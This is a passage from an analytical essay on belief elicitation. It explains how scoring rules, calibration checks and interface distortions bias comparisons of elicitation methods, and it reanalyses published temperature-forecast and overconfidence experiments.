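Dropout can undo this. Suppose half the subjects have beliefs that are wrong by 5 percentage points and the other half by 30, so the average squared belief error is 0.046. If a tedious interface makes half of the badly informed subjects quit, and nobody else, the average falls to 0.032. The remaining subjects will score better even though the interface didn't improve anyone's report.

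Without such selective dropout, only the cross terms can still bias the comparison. They vanish if reporting error is uncorrelated with belief error and at least one of the two averages zero. An interface that lowers every report by exactly 5 points has a constant reporting error, which cannot correlate with belief error. But if beliefs are 10 points too high on average, neither error averages zero, and the shift reduces the average loss by 0.0075.

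Correlation between belief errors and the interface's distortions is the more likely problem, and it can arise even when beliefs are right on average. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and two subjects believe 0.5 and 0.9. If the interface records these beliefs accurately, their squared distances from the truth average 0.04. If it instead moves every report halfway towards 0.5, the first subject still reports 0.5, the second reports 0.7, and the average falls to 0.02. Pulling reports towards the middle reduces the average because people with the most extreme beliefs tend to have overshot. The payoff information in the Pittsburgh experiment pulled many reports towards the middle in this way.

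Researchers can randomise and count who dropped out, but they cannot check the correlation between the error in reporting a belief and the error in the belief itself, because calculating either error requires knowing the belief. They have to base any assumption about the correlation on how the interface works. Slips of the hand are probably only weakly correlated with how wrong a person's belief is, but a pull towards the middle or one end of the scale may be strongly correlated with it.

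### Scoring a whole distribution

With several bins, let j be the bin that contains the outcome. The two rules that Crosetto and de Haan use for temperature forecasts are

quadratic score = 2rⱼ − Σrᵢ²

spherical score = rⱼ / √(Σrᵢ²).

Schlag and colleagues credit the spherical rule to Roby (1964). Both rules are proper, and under both a higher score is better. (In their version of the quadratic rule, Crosetto and de Haan halve the score and add 0.5, which keeps it between 0 and 1 and leaves every ranking unchanged.)

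As Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, set out for the general case, a report's expected quadratic loss exceeds that of the true distribution by the squared distance between the two. The four-part formula therefore carries over, with sums in place of single terms:

expected loss = Σ(rᵢ − bᵢ)² + Σ(bᵢ − pᵢ)² + 2Σ(rᵢ − bᵢ)(bᵢ − pᵢ) + 1 − Σpᵢ².

For the subject who flattened her temperature forecast on Monday evening, this comes to 0.01 + 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.72 = 0.76. If she had entered her belief exactly, it would have been 0 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.72, which is also 0.76. She did misreport her belief, but averaging quadratic scores over any number of such Tuesdays would not reveal the error.

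The number of bins matters too. The table shows scores for five reports over 31 bins when the outcome falls in the middle bin. The last column gives the ranked probability score, a loss that takes distance into account.

| Report | Quadratic score | Spherical score | Ranked probability score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the correct bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% on the correct bin, 70% on the next | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
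| The same share in all 31 bins | 0.03 | 0.18 | 2.58 |
| Everything on the next bin | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything on a bin ten places away | −1 | 0 | 10 |

A subject who has no idea and spreads her report evenly over 31 bins scores 2/31 − 1/31, or about 0.03, on the quadratic rule. A subject who puts everything on one wrong bin scores −1, however close that bin is to the realised outcome. If each bin covers two degrees, she may have missed by only one degree.

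The two proper rules also rank the reports differently. The report with 30 per cent on the correct bin scores slightly worse than the flat report under the quadratic rule, but more than twice as well under the spherical rule. Foster and Hart construct a similar case, a sequence of forecasts in which one forecaster matches another under the quadratic rule but scores worse under the spherical rule. Propriety guarantees that each rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how the rule ranks other reports.

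### Why smooth reports score well

Suppose a report puts a probability of 0.5 on one bin and 0.1 on its neighbour, and the outcome is equally likely to fall in either. If an interface evens them out to 0.3 each, the average probability on the correct bin stays the same. But the sum of squares falls from 0.26 to 0.18, so the expected quadratic score rises by 0.08. Evening out any two equally likely bins raises the expected quadratic score by half the squared difference between them. The expected spherical score also rises, because its numerator is unchanged on average and its denominator shrinks.

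This calculation doesn't use the subject's belief. If she thought 84 degrees much more likely than 82 because she had just seen 84 in a weather app, the smooth report misstates her belief. If she thought them equally likely and set one bar carelessly, the smooth report corrects her mistake. The expected gain is 0.08 in both cases. The argument requires neighbouring bins to have nearly equal true chances, which is usually true of narrow temperature bins.

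Wide reports have a related advantage over narrow ones. If a subject spreads her report evenly over k bins, and the true chance that the outcome falls in one of them is q, her expected quadratic score is (2q − 1)/k. A report on a single bin with a true chance of 15 per cent therefore has an expected score of −0.70. If the report were spread over five bins with a combined true chance of 60 per cent, the expected score would be 0.04. Someone who is wrongly certain of one bin can therefore score much better if the interface spreads her answer over neighbouring bins, and the score does not reveal that the interface has misreported her belief. The advantage disappears when people know a lot. If the single bin had a true chance of 90 per cent, spreading the report would lower the expected score.

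### Rules that take distance into account

The ranked probability score compares the running total of reported probability at each bin, counting from the lowest, with 0 if the outcome is in a higher bin and with 1 otherwise. The score is the sum of the squared differences. A report that puts all the probability one bin away from the outcome has one wrong running total and a loss of 1, while a report that puts it all ten bins away has ten wrong totals and a loss of 10.

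The ranked probability score is also proper, but it can rank reports differently from the quadratic rule. A flat report over 31 bins beats every single-bin guess that misses under the quadratic rule, but loses to a guess that misses by one or two bins under the ranked probability score. Smoothing also no longer improves the score automatically, because evening out the probabilities of two neighbouring bins changes only one cumulative probability, which may move closer to the truth or further from it.

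The quadratic rule produced a tie for the Monday-evening forecast, but the faithful report does better under the ranked probability score. Its excess loss over the true distribution is 0.060, compared with 0.0675 for the flattened report. The ranked probability score adds up the quadratic loss for the event "no warmer than this bin" over all the bins. Each bin's loss has its own cross term, so a different error in her belief could have reversed the ranking, and the result does not show that this rule is better at finding reporting error. If one interface wins under all three rules, the result does not depend on which of them the researcher chose, but all three share the limitation that they do not use the belief.

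When subjects give a single number instead of a distribution, the payment rule determines which number best represents their belief. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, show that subjects do best to report the mean of their belief under a penalty for squared distance, the median under a penalty for absolute distance, and approximately the mode under a fixed bonus for any guess that is close enough. In one of their examples, a skewed belief has a mode of 0.142 and a mean of 0.273. When the subject learns that the truth is 0.17, the mode rises and the mean falls. A researcher who paid the fixed bonus and then scored the answers by squared error would count a faithful report of the mode as a mistake.

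### Many subjects and one outcome

The scores discussed so far are expected scores. A researcher who asks about one Tuesday observes only the score for that day's outcome, because Tuesday has only one maximum temperature. The table shows how the Monday-evening subject's belief and her flattened report would each score under the quadratic rule, depending on that temperature.

| Maximum temperature | True chance | Score of the belief | Score of the flattened report | Lead of the faithful report |
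|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18 °C | 5% | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| 18 to 20 °C | 10% | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| 20 to 22 °C | 35% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 to 24 °C | 35% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Above 24 °C | 15% | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Expected score | | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

If a thousand subjects all share her belief, and half use a faithful interface while the other half use one that flattens their reports, the faithful interface leads by exactly 0.05 at 23 °C but would have trailed by 0.15 at 25 °C. Either result would be overwhelmingly significant in a statistical test because the scores within each group do not vary, yet the expected difference is zero.

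Real subjects differ from one another, but the logic is the same. Recruiting more of them gives a more precise comparison of the two groups on that Tuesday. The margin of error describes how the result might change with different subjects, but it cannot describe how the result would change with different weather, because all the subjects share a single day's weather.

The researcher needs more outcomes to estimate the expected difference. With the figures in the table, the lead varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it would take about 65 independent days to bring the standard error down to 0.01. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so 65 consecutive days would provide less information than 65 independent ones. The researcher would do better to ask each subject about several places and seasons, and to treat the event as well as the subject as a unit in the analysis.

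Averaging the score over many Tuesdays removes the random variation from individual outcomes, but not the cross term. The average converges to the expected loss, which still combines all four parts.

### Calibration over many events

With many events, a researcher can also check whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Dawid's definition of a well-calibrated forecaster. Among the days on which the forecaster gave a probability of rain close to some value, the proportion on which it rained must match that value, and this must hold for every value. They also quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimists among the pundits he studied gave a 65 per cent probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time.

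Calibration compares reports with outcomes, so, like a score, it mixes errors in belief with errors in reporting. Tetlock's optimists may have believed their forecasts or exaggerated in public. Good calibration is just as ambiguous, because the two errors can cancel. A risk-averse subject who believed 70 per cent but reported 62 would be perfectly calibrated if the events happened 62 per cent of the time.

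Calibration is also a poor measure of how much a forecaster knows. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100 per cent and 0 per cent on alternate days and is always right, while another announces 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average quadratic loss is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. This loss is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part is small when the days that received the same probability are nearly all wet or nearly all dry.

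Splitting the score into calibration and refinement gives a researcher some evidence of how an interface has altered reported beliefs. If the interface changes the numbers but still records different beliefs as different numbers, the groups of days stay the same and only calibration can change. If it records both 60 and 80 as 70, it merges two groups, and refinement can worsen too. But a subject who cannot tell the two kinds of day apart would also merge them, so poor refinement does not show whether the interface or her knowledge is at fault.

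### Forecasters without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the weather. They describe forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, that picks the sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster has to randomise, because a fixed rule can be badly miscalibrated if it rains whenever the rule gives rain a chance below 50 per cent and stays dry whenever the rule gives 50 or more.

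In their later survey, Foster and Vohra sketch a proof. Suppose the forecaster knows how Nature chooses the weather, including any random element, but not the result. Each day she can work out the chance of rain given the past and announce it, rounded to a fixed grid such as whole percentages. After enough days, the frequency of rain on days with the same forecast will be close to that forecast, so she has a good reply to anything Nature might do. The numbers of days and possible forecasts are finite, so the minimax theorem for zero-sum games applies. By this theorem, a player who has a good reply to every random strategy of her opponent also has one random strategy that does well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing how Nature chooses the weather.

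Stricter tests have the same problem. A researcher could check calibration separately on odd and even days, or on days after rain, and a suitable randomised procedure would still pass. The survey reports a result by Sandroni about tests that are decided after a fixed number of days and almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true chances. For every such test, some procedure without knowledge of the true chances passes just as reliably.

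These theorems limit what a good calibration record can prove. They do not describe how subjects behave, since the procedure needs a long series of forecasts with an outcome after each, and people in a twenty-minute online study are unlikely to be using it. A subject could more plausibly achieve calibration by reporting the base rate every time. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a subject who says 30 per cent every morning will have a calibrated record, even if she privately thinks that rain is very unlikely today and very likely tomorrow.

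### Random error that looks like overconfidence

A bad calibration record can mislead too. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) compared two groups of studies that seemed to contradict each other. People generally seemed underconfident when researchers took events with a known probability and looked at what people said about them, but overconfident when researchers took all the answers given with a given level of confidence and looked at how many were right. Erev and his colleagues reanalysed data from three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on how they analysed it. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people's reports are their true judgements plus random error.

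For example, suppose a subject judges many events whose true chances are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, with equally many of each. Her beliefs match these chances exactly. She reports her belief on 60 per cent of the questions and one of the five values at random on the rest.

| Value | Average report when the true chance has this value | How often the event happens when the report has this value |
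|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 26% |
| 30% | 38% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 90% | 74% | 74% |

A respondent who makes slips in her reports can look both underconfident and overconfident when she is neither. Her reports average 74 per cent for events with a 90 per cent chance, so a researcher who groups events by their true chance calls her underconfident. Events she rated at 90 per cent happen only 74 per cent of the time, so a researcher who groups events by her reports calls her overconfident. That frequency is low because many of her reports of 90 per cent are slips about less likely events.

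The effect grows with the amount of error. If reporting errors average zero and are independent of beliefs, and beliefs are correct, the best-fitting line through the calibration plot has a slope of

variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of reporting errors).

Without error, the slope is 1 and the plot follows the diagonal. When the two variances are equal, the slope is one half and the subject looks badly overconfident at both ends of the scale. An interface that makes people clumsy will therefore make them look overconfident.

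Overconfidence may still sometimes be real. Harvey (1997) objects that those who call it an artefact of random error appear to use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) criticises the 1994 paper in the same journal that had published it. "Overconfident" can mean that a person's beliefs are too extreme or that her reports are, and a calibration plot shows only the reports. A researcher can roughly estimate the random error by asking the same questions twice and measuring how much the answers vary. She can then calculate how much overconfidence that error would produce and see whether any is left over. This check misses any mistake that a subject repeats both times.

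Random slips are easier to detect than systematic distortions when comparing interfaces. If the slips average zero and are unrelated to the subject's belief and the true chance, the cross term is zero on average and the slips add to the loss. The lapses in the example don't fully meet these conditions, but they still raise the average loss by 0.064 above that of a faithful interface, a difference that would be detectable with enough events. Systematic distortions, such as flattening and smoothing, can go undetected in an outcome score or even improve it.

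### When only the forecast matters

Whether all this is a defect depends on what the researcher wants the reports for. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) discusses statisticians who ask an expert for a distribution to use as the starting point of a Bayesian analysis. These statisticians want a method that accurately reproduces what the expert knows. An interface that changed her forecasts would fail at this, even if the changes improved their score against realised outcomes.

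Suppose a café owner wants to know whether tomorrow will be warmer than 22 °C, and the true chance is 0.6. A report of 0.7 serves her better than a report of 0.9, even if the forecaster believed 0.9. The cross term spoils the comparison for someone studying beliefs, but it belongs in her calculation because it is part of how far the report is from the truth.

She can go further and correct the forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a simple procedure that replaces each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. If only half of the days he gave an 80 per cent chance of being warm were warm, the owner treats his next forecast of 80 per cent as 50 per cent. In the long run, this removes the loss due to poor calibration and keeps any skill he has in telling warm days from other days. People can use the corrected numbers even though they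 are no longer his beliefs.

The café owner still has to choose a score that fits her decision. Suppose an extra waiter costs her 100 euros and brings in 200 euros if the day is warm, so she should hire one whenever the chance of a warm day is above 50 per cent. If the true chance is 0.6, reports of 0.9 and 0.7 both lead her to hire, which earns her 20 euros on average. A report of 0.45 has a lower expected quadratic loss than 0.9 (about 0.26 against 0.33), but it would lead her not to hire, and she would miss out on the 20 euros. Foster and Hart point out that every decision of this kind generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the loss from a forecast is the loss from acting on it. The café owner should judge an interface by the rule that her hiring decision generates.

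## Experiments that score elicited beliefs against realised outcomes

Besides the copying task, Crosetto and de Haan asked their subjects to forecast New York City's maximum temperature on 4 July 2022, about two weeks ahead. Subjects used the same interface to divide the probability among 31 bins of 2°F each, on a scale from 60 to 120°F. They then answered the same question for 4 July 2042. They earned nothing for accuracy. The maximum on 4 July 2022 was 85°F.

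The economists expected everyone to have some idea of New York's summer weather. They also expected beliefs to be roughly the same across groups, because people were assigned at random and each group had about 90 of them. Every row of the table except the first leaves out subjects who never touched the interface.

| | Click-and-Drag | Distribution | Slider | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touched the interface | 3.2% | 19.6% | 4.4% | 14.1% |
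| Mean forecast for 2022 | 87.6°F | 89.6°F | 85.0°F | 86.0°F |
| Mean forecast for 2042 | 90.0°F | 92.1°F | 87.0°F | 88.9°F |
| Width of the published 95% interval, 2022 | 23.2°F | 41.6°F | 55.8°F | 65.9°F |
| Average probability on the correct bin | 5.7% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Put everything on one bin | 0% | 0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Quadratic score | 0.530 | 0.507 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Spherical score | 0.246 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 0.164 |

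The Slider group's mean forecast almost exactly matched the outcome of 85, and the Text group's did not differ significantly from it. The Click-and-Drag and Distribution groups' mean forecasts were significantly too high. Yet Click-and-Drag users had the best scores under both rules. Under the quadratic rule, their lead had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.65 over Text, 0.50 over Slider and 0.49 over Distribution. Under the spherical rule, the effect sizes were 0.69, 0.46 and 0.56, respectively.

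### How a group can be right when its members are wrong

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 85°F. Four subjects each put all their probability on a single temperature, choosing 71, 79, 91 and 99°F respectively. Their average is exactly right, but even the closest missed by six degrees, and all four score 0 on the economists' version of the quadratic rule. Four other subjects each spread their probability evenly from 78 to 99°F. Their average of 88.5°F is too high, but each put 9 per cent on the correct bin and scores 0.55.

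The two results differ because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but their squares do not:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

The first group's mean forecasts have an average error of zero and an average squared error of 116. The second group's have an average error of 3.5 and an average squared error of about 12.

Crosetto and de Haan explain the Slider and Text results this way and call it a "wisdom of the crowd" effect. But errors cancel only if the reports happen to be centred on the day's temperature. If the maximum had been 95°F, the same Slider reports would have been ten degrees too low on average. A mean forecast that matches one day's weather is therefore weak evidence for an interface.

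The article describes its published intervals as 95 per cent confidence intervals for the mean forecast, but they are far too wide for that. The lower limits for Slider and Text are 57.1 and 53.0°F, yet no subject could have a mean below 60°F, the lowest temperature on the scale. The test of whether the Click-and-Drag mean differed from 85°F implies a standard error of about 0.44 degrees, so an ordinary confidence interval would run from about 86.8 to 88.5°F. Crosetto and de Haan say they calculated an interval for each of the 31 bars, and they may have combined these into one. If so, the widths would reflect how much subjects disagreed about the height of individual bars, which would fit the jagged averages for Slider and Text.

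### What the quadratic score rewarded

The economists calculate the quadratic score as 0.5 + rⱼ − ½Σrᵢ², where rᵢ is the probability reported for bin i and j is the correct bin. The last term is a penalty for concentrated reports, which is 0.5 for a report on one bin and 0.016 for a report spread evenly over all 31. A group's average score therefore depends on its average probability on the correct bin and its average penalty. The article gives the average scores and probabilities, so the average penalties can be calculated from them.

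| | Click-and-Drag | Distribution | Slider | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the correct bin | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Penalty for concentration | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| Score | 0.530 | 0.507 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

Click-and-Drag leads Slider by 0.058 and Text by 0.066, but the correct bin contributes only 0.008 and 0.011 of these leads. The rest comes from the penalty, which depends only on the reports and was therefore fixed before anyone knew the temperature on 4 July. The correct bin contributes about half of Click-and-Drag's smaller lead over Distribution.

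The comparison with Slider therefore depends less on one day's weather than it first appears. Slider would have overtaken Click-and-Drag on another day only if its users had put, on average, at least five percentage points more on the correct bin than Click-and-Drag users did. That might have happened at one of the tall peaks in the Slider average, but it could not have happened at many temperatures. However, because Click-and-Drag's lead hardly depends on the temperature, it is weak evidence of which users knew more about the temperature. The lead mainly shows that Click-and-Drag users spread their reports more widely.

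A few people account for much of the difference. The 8.5 per cent of Slider users who chose a single bin contribute about 0.04 of their group's penalty of 0.077. In the Text group, users who chose a single bin contribute about 0.03 of the penalty of 0.082.

A subject who knew nothing about New York's weather and gave every bin the same probability would have scored 0.516, better than the averages for Distribution, Slider and Text and only slightly worse than the average for Click-and-Drag. A good forecaster could not have done much better. Someone who spread her report evenly over ten bins, with a true chance of 90 per cent that one of them was correct, would expect to score 0.54. Under the spherical rule, giving every bin the same probability scores 0.180, which beats only the Text group.

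### Whether the interface changed the reports

The single-bin reports are better evidence about the interfaces than the scores are, because they can be compared without knowing the outcome. Random assignment should have put about the same number of very confident people in each group, yet none of the Click-and-Drag or Distribution users chose a single bin. Either Slider and Text led some people to report more certainty than they felt, or the other two tools led some people to report less. Crosetto and de Haan attribute the single-bin reports to the tedium of setting bars one by one. The first explanation is more plausible, since few people can be certain two weeks ahead which two-degree bin will contain the maximum temperature. Raising one bar is also a quick way to enter a best guess.

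The mean forecasts also differ, with a 4.6-degree gap between Slider and Distribution. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Distribution's starting curve may partly explain it. The middle of the scale was 90°F, and if the temperature screen opened with a centred curve, as the copying screens did, subjects who barely moved it would have reported a mean close to 90. Excluding subjects who never touched the handles doesn't remove those who moved the curve only slightly.

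Click-and-Drag had no starting curve, but wide reports can have a similar effect. Suppose a subject's best guess is 85°F on a scale whose midpoint is 90°F. She puts 60 per cent of her probability close to 85°F and spreads the other 40 per cent in a low, flat line across the whole scale. Her mean is then 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 90 = 87°F. Crosetto and de Haan say that Slider and Text users put less probability in the tails, but the experiment cannot determine whether a low line like this is part of the subject's belief or just an easy shape to draw.

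According to the summary of Crosetto and de Haan's working paper, subjects overshot by about 2°F on average and the interface by and large did not affect their forecasts. The average of the four published means is about two degrees too high, but the errors of individual groups range from almost zero to 4.6 degrees. The claim that the interface had little effect fits the expected warming between 2022 and 2042 much better. Every group expected between 2.0 and 2.9 degrees, so any of the tools would have given a researcher a similar estimate of how much warming people expect. For the level and shape of the forecasts, the published article's conclusion that the interface matters has more support.

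Excluding idle subjects complicates some of these comparisons. People who ignored the Text or Distribution screen might have answered carelessly if required to answer, in which case leaving them out makes those two interfaces look better than they are. But they may have ignored the screen because they had no idea what to say, and if they had given flat reports instead, the Text average would have been higher. The comparison between Click-and-Drag and Slider largely avoids this problem because the two groups lost similar shares of their subjects.

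Crosetto and de Haan say this task is harder to evaluate than the copying task because they cannot know what subjects believed. Past maximum temperatures for early July could serve as a rough substitute for the true chances, but they would not show whether a subject gave a wide report because they were uncertain or because the tool made wide reports convenient.

### Asking about every interval

Psychologists have used realised temperatures to study overprecision, which means being too sure that one knows the right answer. In the usual test, people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. If far fewer than 90 per cent of the ranges contain the answer, the ranges are too narrow.

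Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed dividing the whole scale into intervals and asking for the probability of each one. They expected this to make people consider values they would otherwise overlook. In their first experiment, 103 people from Pittsburgh forecast the city's maximum temperature one month ahead in three formats. In one format, people gave a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the temperature. In another, they gave a low value with a 5 per cent chance that the temperature would be below it, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance that it would be above it. In the new format, they gave a probability for each of nine intervals, most of them ten degrees wide.

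To compare the formats, the researchers turned each set of interval probabilities into a 90 per cent range. They started with the most likely interval and added its neighbours until the total reached 90 per cent, taking only part of the last interval if that was enough.

| Format | Ranges that contained the temperature | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent range | 73.8% | 23.6°F |
| Separate low and high values | 73.8% | 33.2°F |
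| Probability for every interval | 88.3% | 31.8°F |

The new format's ranges contained the true temperature close to the intended 90 per cent of the time. They were wider than the ordinary ranges, but their midpoints were not significantly closer to the truth, so people expressed more doubt but did not seem to know more about the temperature. Asking for low and high values separately produced slightly wider ranges than the new format, yet those ranges missed more often. Haran and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme answers, which raised the average width and were not possible in the new format.

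In a second experiment, 116 people on Mechanical Turk forecast the temperature in Washington, DC. Each person used only one format, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Only 29.2 per cent of the ordinary ranges contained the temperature, compared with 73.9 per cent of those from the new format, which is still well below 90 per cent.

These percentages rest on very few outcomes. The temperatures fell between 67 and 73°F in the first experiment and between 31 and 40°F in the second. A hit rate of 88 per cent in Pittsburgh therefore means that 88 per cent of people gave ranges that included a temperature of about 70°F. If those days had been unusually hot, the same ranges might have missed much more often, and the researchers would have found overprecision with the new format too. Wider ranges also hit more often, regardless of why they are wider.

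One possible reason is the size of the intervals. Suppose a subject is 90 per cent sure that a temperature lies between 66 and 74°F, a range of eight degrees. With ten-degree intervals, she might give 50 per cent to 60–69 and 50 per cent to 70–79. The researchers' procedure would then take all of one interval and four fifths of the other, giving a range of 18 degrees, more than twice as wide as the range she has in mind.

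The second experiment offers some evidence that the size of the intervals affects the answer more than the length of the scale does. The width of the ranges varied with the length of the scale and the number of intervals. But two groups that both had ten-degree intervals, and should have had similar beliefs, gave ranges of 33.4 and 33.5°F, even though one group's scale was twice as long as the other's.

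### Whether people became less confident

If considering every interval really makes people less sure, they should also express less confidence when asked in another way. Hu and Simmons tested this in ten preregistered studies in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* Participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some then built a distribution, while others gave a 90 per cent range or did neither. Everyone answered the same questions about how confident they were in their prediction. In two of the studies, some or all of the participants who built a distribution made their prediction afterwards.

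Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier finding. In most of the studies where they could compare range widths, distributions did produce significantly wider ranges. But building a distribution usually made people more confident in their predictions.

The table uses figures from Hu and Simmons's supplementary materials for six studies. "Accurate" is the share of predictions that fell within five points of the answer in most studies, and within three in Study 6. "Stated" is the average probability that participants gave for being that close.

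| Study and subject | Accurate, no distribution | Stated, no distribution | Accurate, with distribution | Stated, with distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, American football | 38.6% | 58.7% | 36.1% | 63.0% |
| 6, American football | 25.2% | 49.3% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| 7, preferences | 26.1% | 47.2% | 25.8% | 50.0% |
| 8, preferences | 16.9% | 49.8% | 18.9% | 52.1% |
| 9, basketball | 33.3% | 56.6% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
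| 10, basketball | 41.6% | 55.8% | 42.0% | 61.0% |

Participants were already overconfident, and the distribution raised their stated probability by two to five percentage points. The increase was significant in Studies 2, 9 and 10. In Studies 6 and 8, only a separate confidence rating, on a scale from 1 to 9, rose significantly. Study 4 found no effect on either measure. Hu and Simmons describe the overall effect as small but positive, which seems fair.

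Like the temperature experiments, each study had only a few outcomes. The five sports studies together covered 19 games. The small number matters less here because Hu and Simmons used the outcomes only to establish that people were overconfident. They found the effect of the distribution by comparing the stated confidence of randomly assigned groups, which does not depend on who won.

The wider ranges and the higher confidence can come from the same report. Suppose a participant assigns probabilities of 3, 3, 4, 80, 4, 3 and 3 per cent to seven ten-point intervals. Haran and colleagues' procedure turns this into a range about 37 points wide, so she looks cautious. But she has also just put an 80 per cent chance on the middle interval, which may make her surer of her prediction.

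Some of the small probabilities at the edges may not reflect beliefs. In Studies 9 and 10, Hu and Simmons asked one group to mark every interval that might contain the answer and then to build a distribution. More than 60 per cent of them gave some probability to intervals they had not marked. Perhaps they thought they were expected to use every slider on the screen. They may also have changed their minds, or left an interval unmarked because it was merely unlikely. If the first explanation is right, the format adds a reporting error that makes ranges wider and raises the hit rate.

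In those two studies, assigning probabilities to the possible intervals increased confidence, whether or not people had marked the intervals first. Marking them without assigning probabilities did not. Hu and Simmons conclude that dividing up the probability reinforces what people already think. This complicates any test of the format, since a tool that changes a belief while recording it might capture the new belief accurately but not the original one.

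Haran and colleagues reported that people who had used the new format first went on to give wider ordinary ranges. This suggested that the format had changed how people think, and the comparison did not depend on converting one format into another. Hu and Simmons ran what they consider a cleaner version of that test with 1,915 people and could not reproduce the result.

None of this shows that an ordinary 90 per cent range is a faithful report of someone's beliefs. People may give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. In a forum post, Mandelkern and a co-author argue that questions about ranges encourage people to trade accuracy for information. In their example, Joe has a 45 per cent chance of winning an election, Don 35 and Ron 20. The guess "Joe or Don" has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but "Joe" is more specific. Schlag and colleagues cite similar evidence from Yaniv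 and Foster, whose subjects seemed to treat a 50 per cent range as the right compromise between accuracy and precision, even when the researchers had asked for a much higher level of confidence.

On this view, a narrow range is a reporting error, because the person knows that the answer may well lie outside it. The interval format could then bring the report closer to both the belief and the outcome. But a format that adds unwanted probability at the edges would also improve the hit rate, so we cannot tell from the hit rate whether the report has moved closer to the belief.

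### Where more outcomes could come from

Field studies could avoid the problem of a single shared outcome by asking each person about an outcome of her own, such as her harvest or income. A hundred farmers would then provide a hundred outcomes, although one bad season could affect them all. The researcher would have to assign the question formats at random and return later to record the outcomes. Such studies also reach people unlike the usual online participants. Schlag and colleagues cite a survey by Delavande and colleagues (2011) on asking for beliefs in developing countries, where some respondents have little experience with numbers.

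Luck affects the results less in laboratory experiments that ask subjects what another subject will do, because with enough people the frequency of each action comes close to its true probability. Subjects' false beliefs still affect the results, which may help explain why two such experiments comparing elicitation methods reached opposite conclusions.

### The quadratic rule against a plain question

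Schlag and colleagues report conflicting results. Wang (2011) favoured the quadratic rule, while Hollard and colleagues (2010) favoured the plain question. Both results could be correct even if the rule distorted reports in the same way in both experiments.

Suppose subjects in two experiments believe an action has a 70 per cent probability. They report 70 per cent when simply asked, but under the quadratic rule, risk aversion lowers their report to 62 per cent. The experiments differ only in how often people take the action.

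| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 60% | 75% |
| Error of the plain answer, 70% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Error under the quadratic rule, 62% | 2 points | 13 points |
| Apparent winner | Quadratic rule | Plain question |

The quadratic rule scores better than the plain question whenever the frequency is below 66 per cent, which is halfway between the two reports. The rule pulls reports towards the middle. In Experiment A, this partly offsets the error in the subjects' beliefs, which are too extreme. In Experiment B, it adds to the error because the beliefs are already too moderate. The plain question reflects the subjects' beliefs more accurately in both experiments.

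Some evidence supports the assumption behind this example. Schlag and colleagues conclude that when methods produce significantly different reports, the differences tend to be those expected from subjects who dislike risk. But this does not show that Wang's subjects had more extreme beliefs than Hollard's, as the explanation requires.

Differences in effort could also produce the conflict. Suppose beliefs are correct at 70 per cent, the quadratic rule lowers every report to 62, and carelessness scatters answers to the plain question around 70. The quadratic rule then has the smaller average squared error only if the standard deviation of those answers is more than eight points. The rule could therefore be more accurate than the plain question among inattentive subjects and less accurate among careful ones, even if both groups hold the same beliefs.

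The two explanations predict different patterns. If belief errors are responsible, plain answers should be too extreme on average in Wang's experiment and too moderate in Hollard's. If carelessness is responsible, plain answers should vary more in Wang's experiment, especially when the same person answers the same question twice. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because an average plain answer can contain reporting error. Asking the same subjects about known chances would show how strongly the rule pulls their reports towards the middle, which would help if the rule has a similar effect on reports of their own beliefs.

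Schlag and colleagues suggest that such conflicts may also arise because complicated methods suit subjects who are good at mathematics, and because incentives matter more when people have a strong reason to misreport. Studies also disagree about the quadratic and linear rules. Phillips and Edwards (1966) preferred the linear rule, while Palfrey and Wang (2009) found the opposite. Schlag and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers compare methods on the kinds of questions and subjects they intend to study. This is sensible advice for obtaining good forecasts, but a researcher who wants faithful reports would also need to know which way those subjects' beliefs are wrong.

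## Checks against the subject's other answers and choices

Without a known distribution or an outcome, a researcher can still compare a report with something else the same person says or does. Hu and Simmons, for example, compared participants' reported distributions with their stated confidence. The other answer or choice is not the belief itself either, so each check must assume how it should relate to the report.

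### Asking the same question twice

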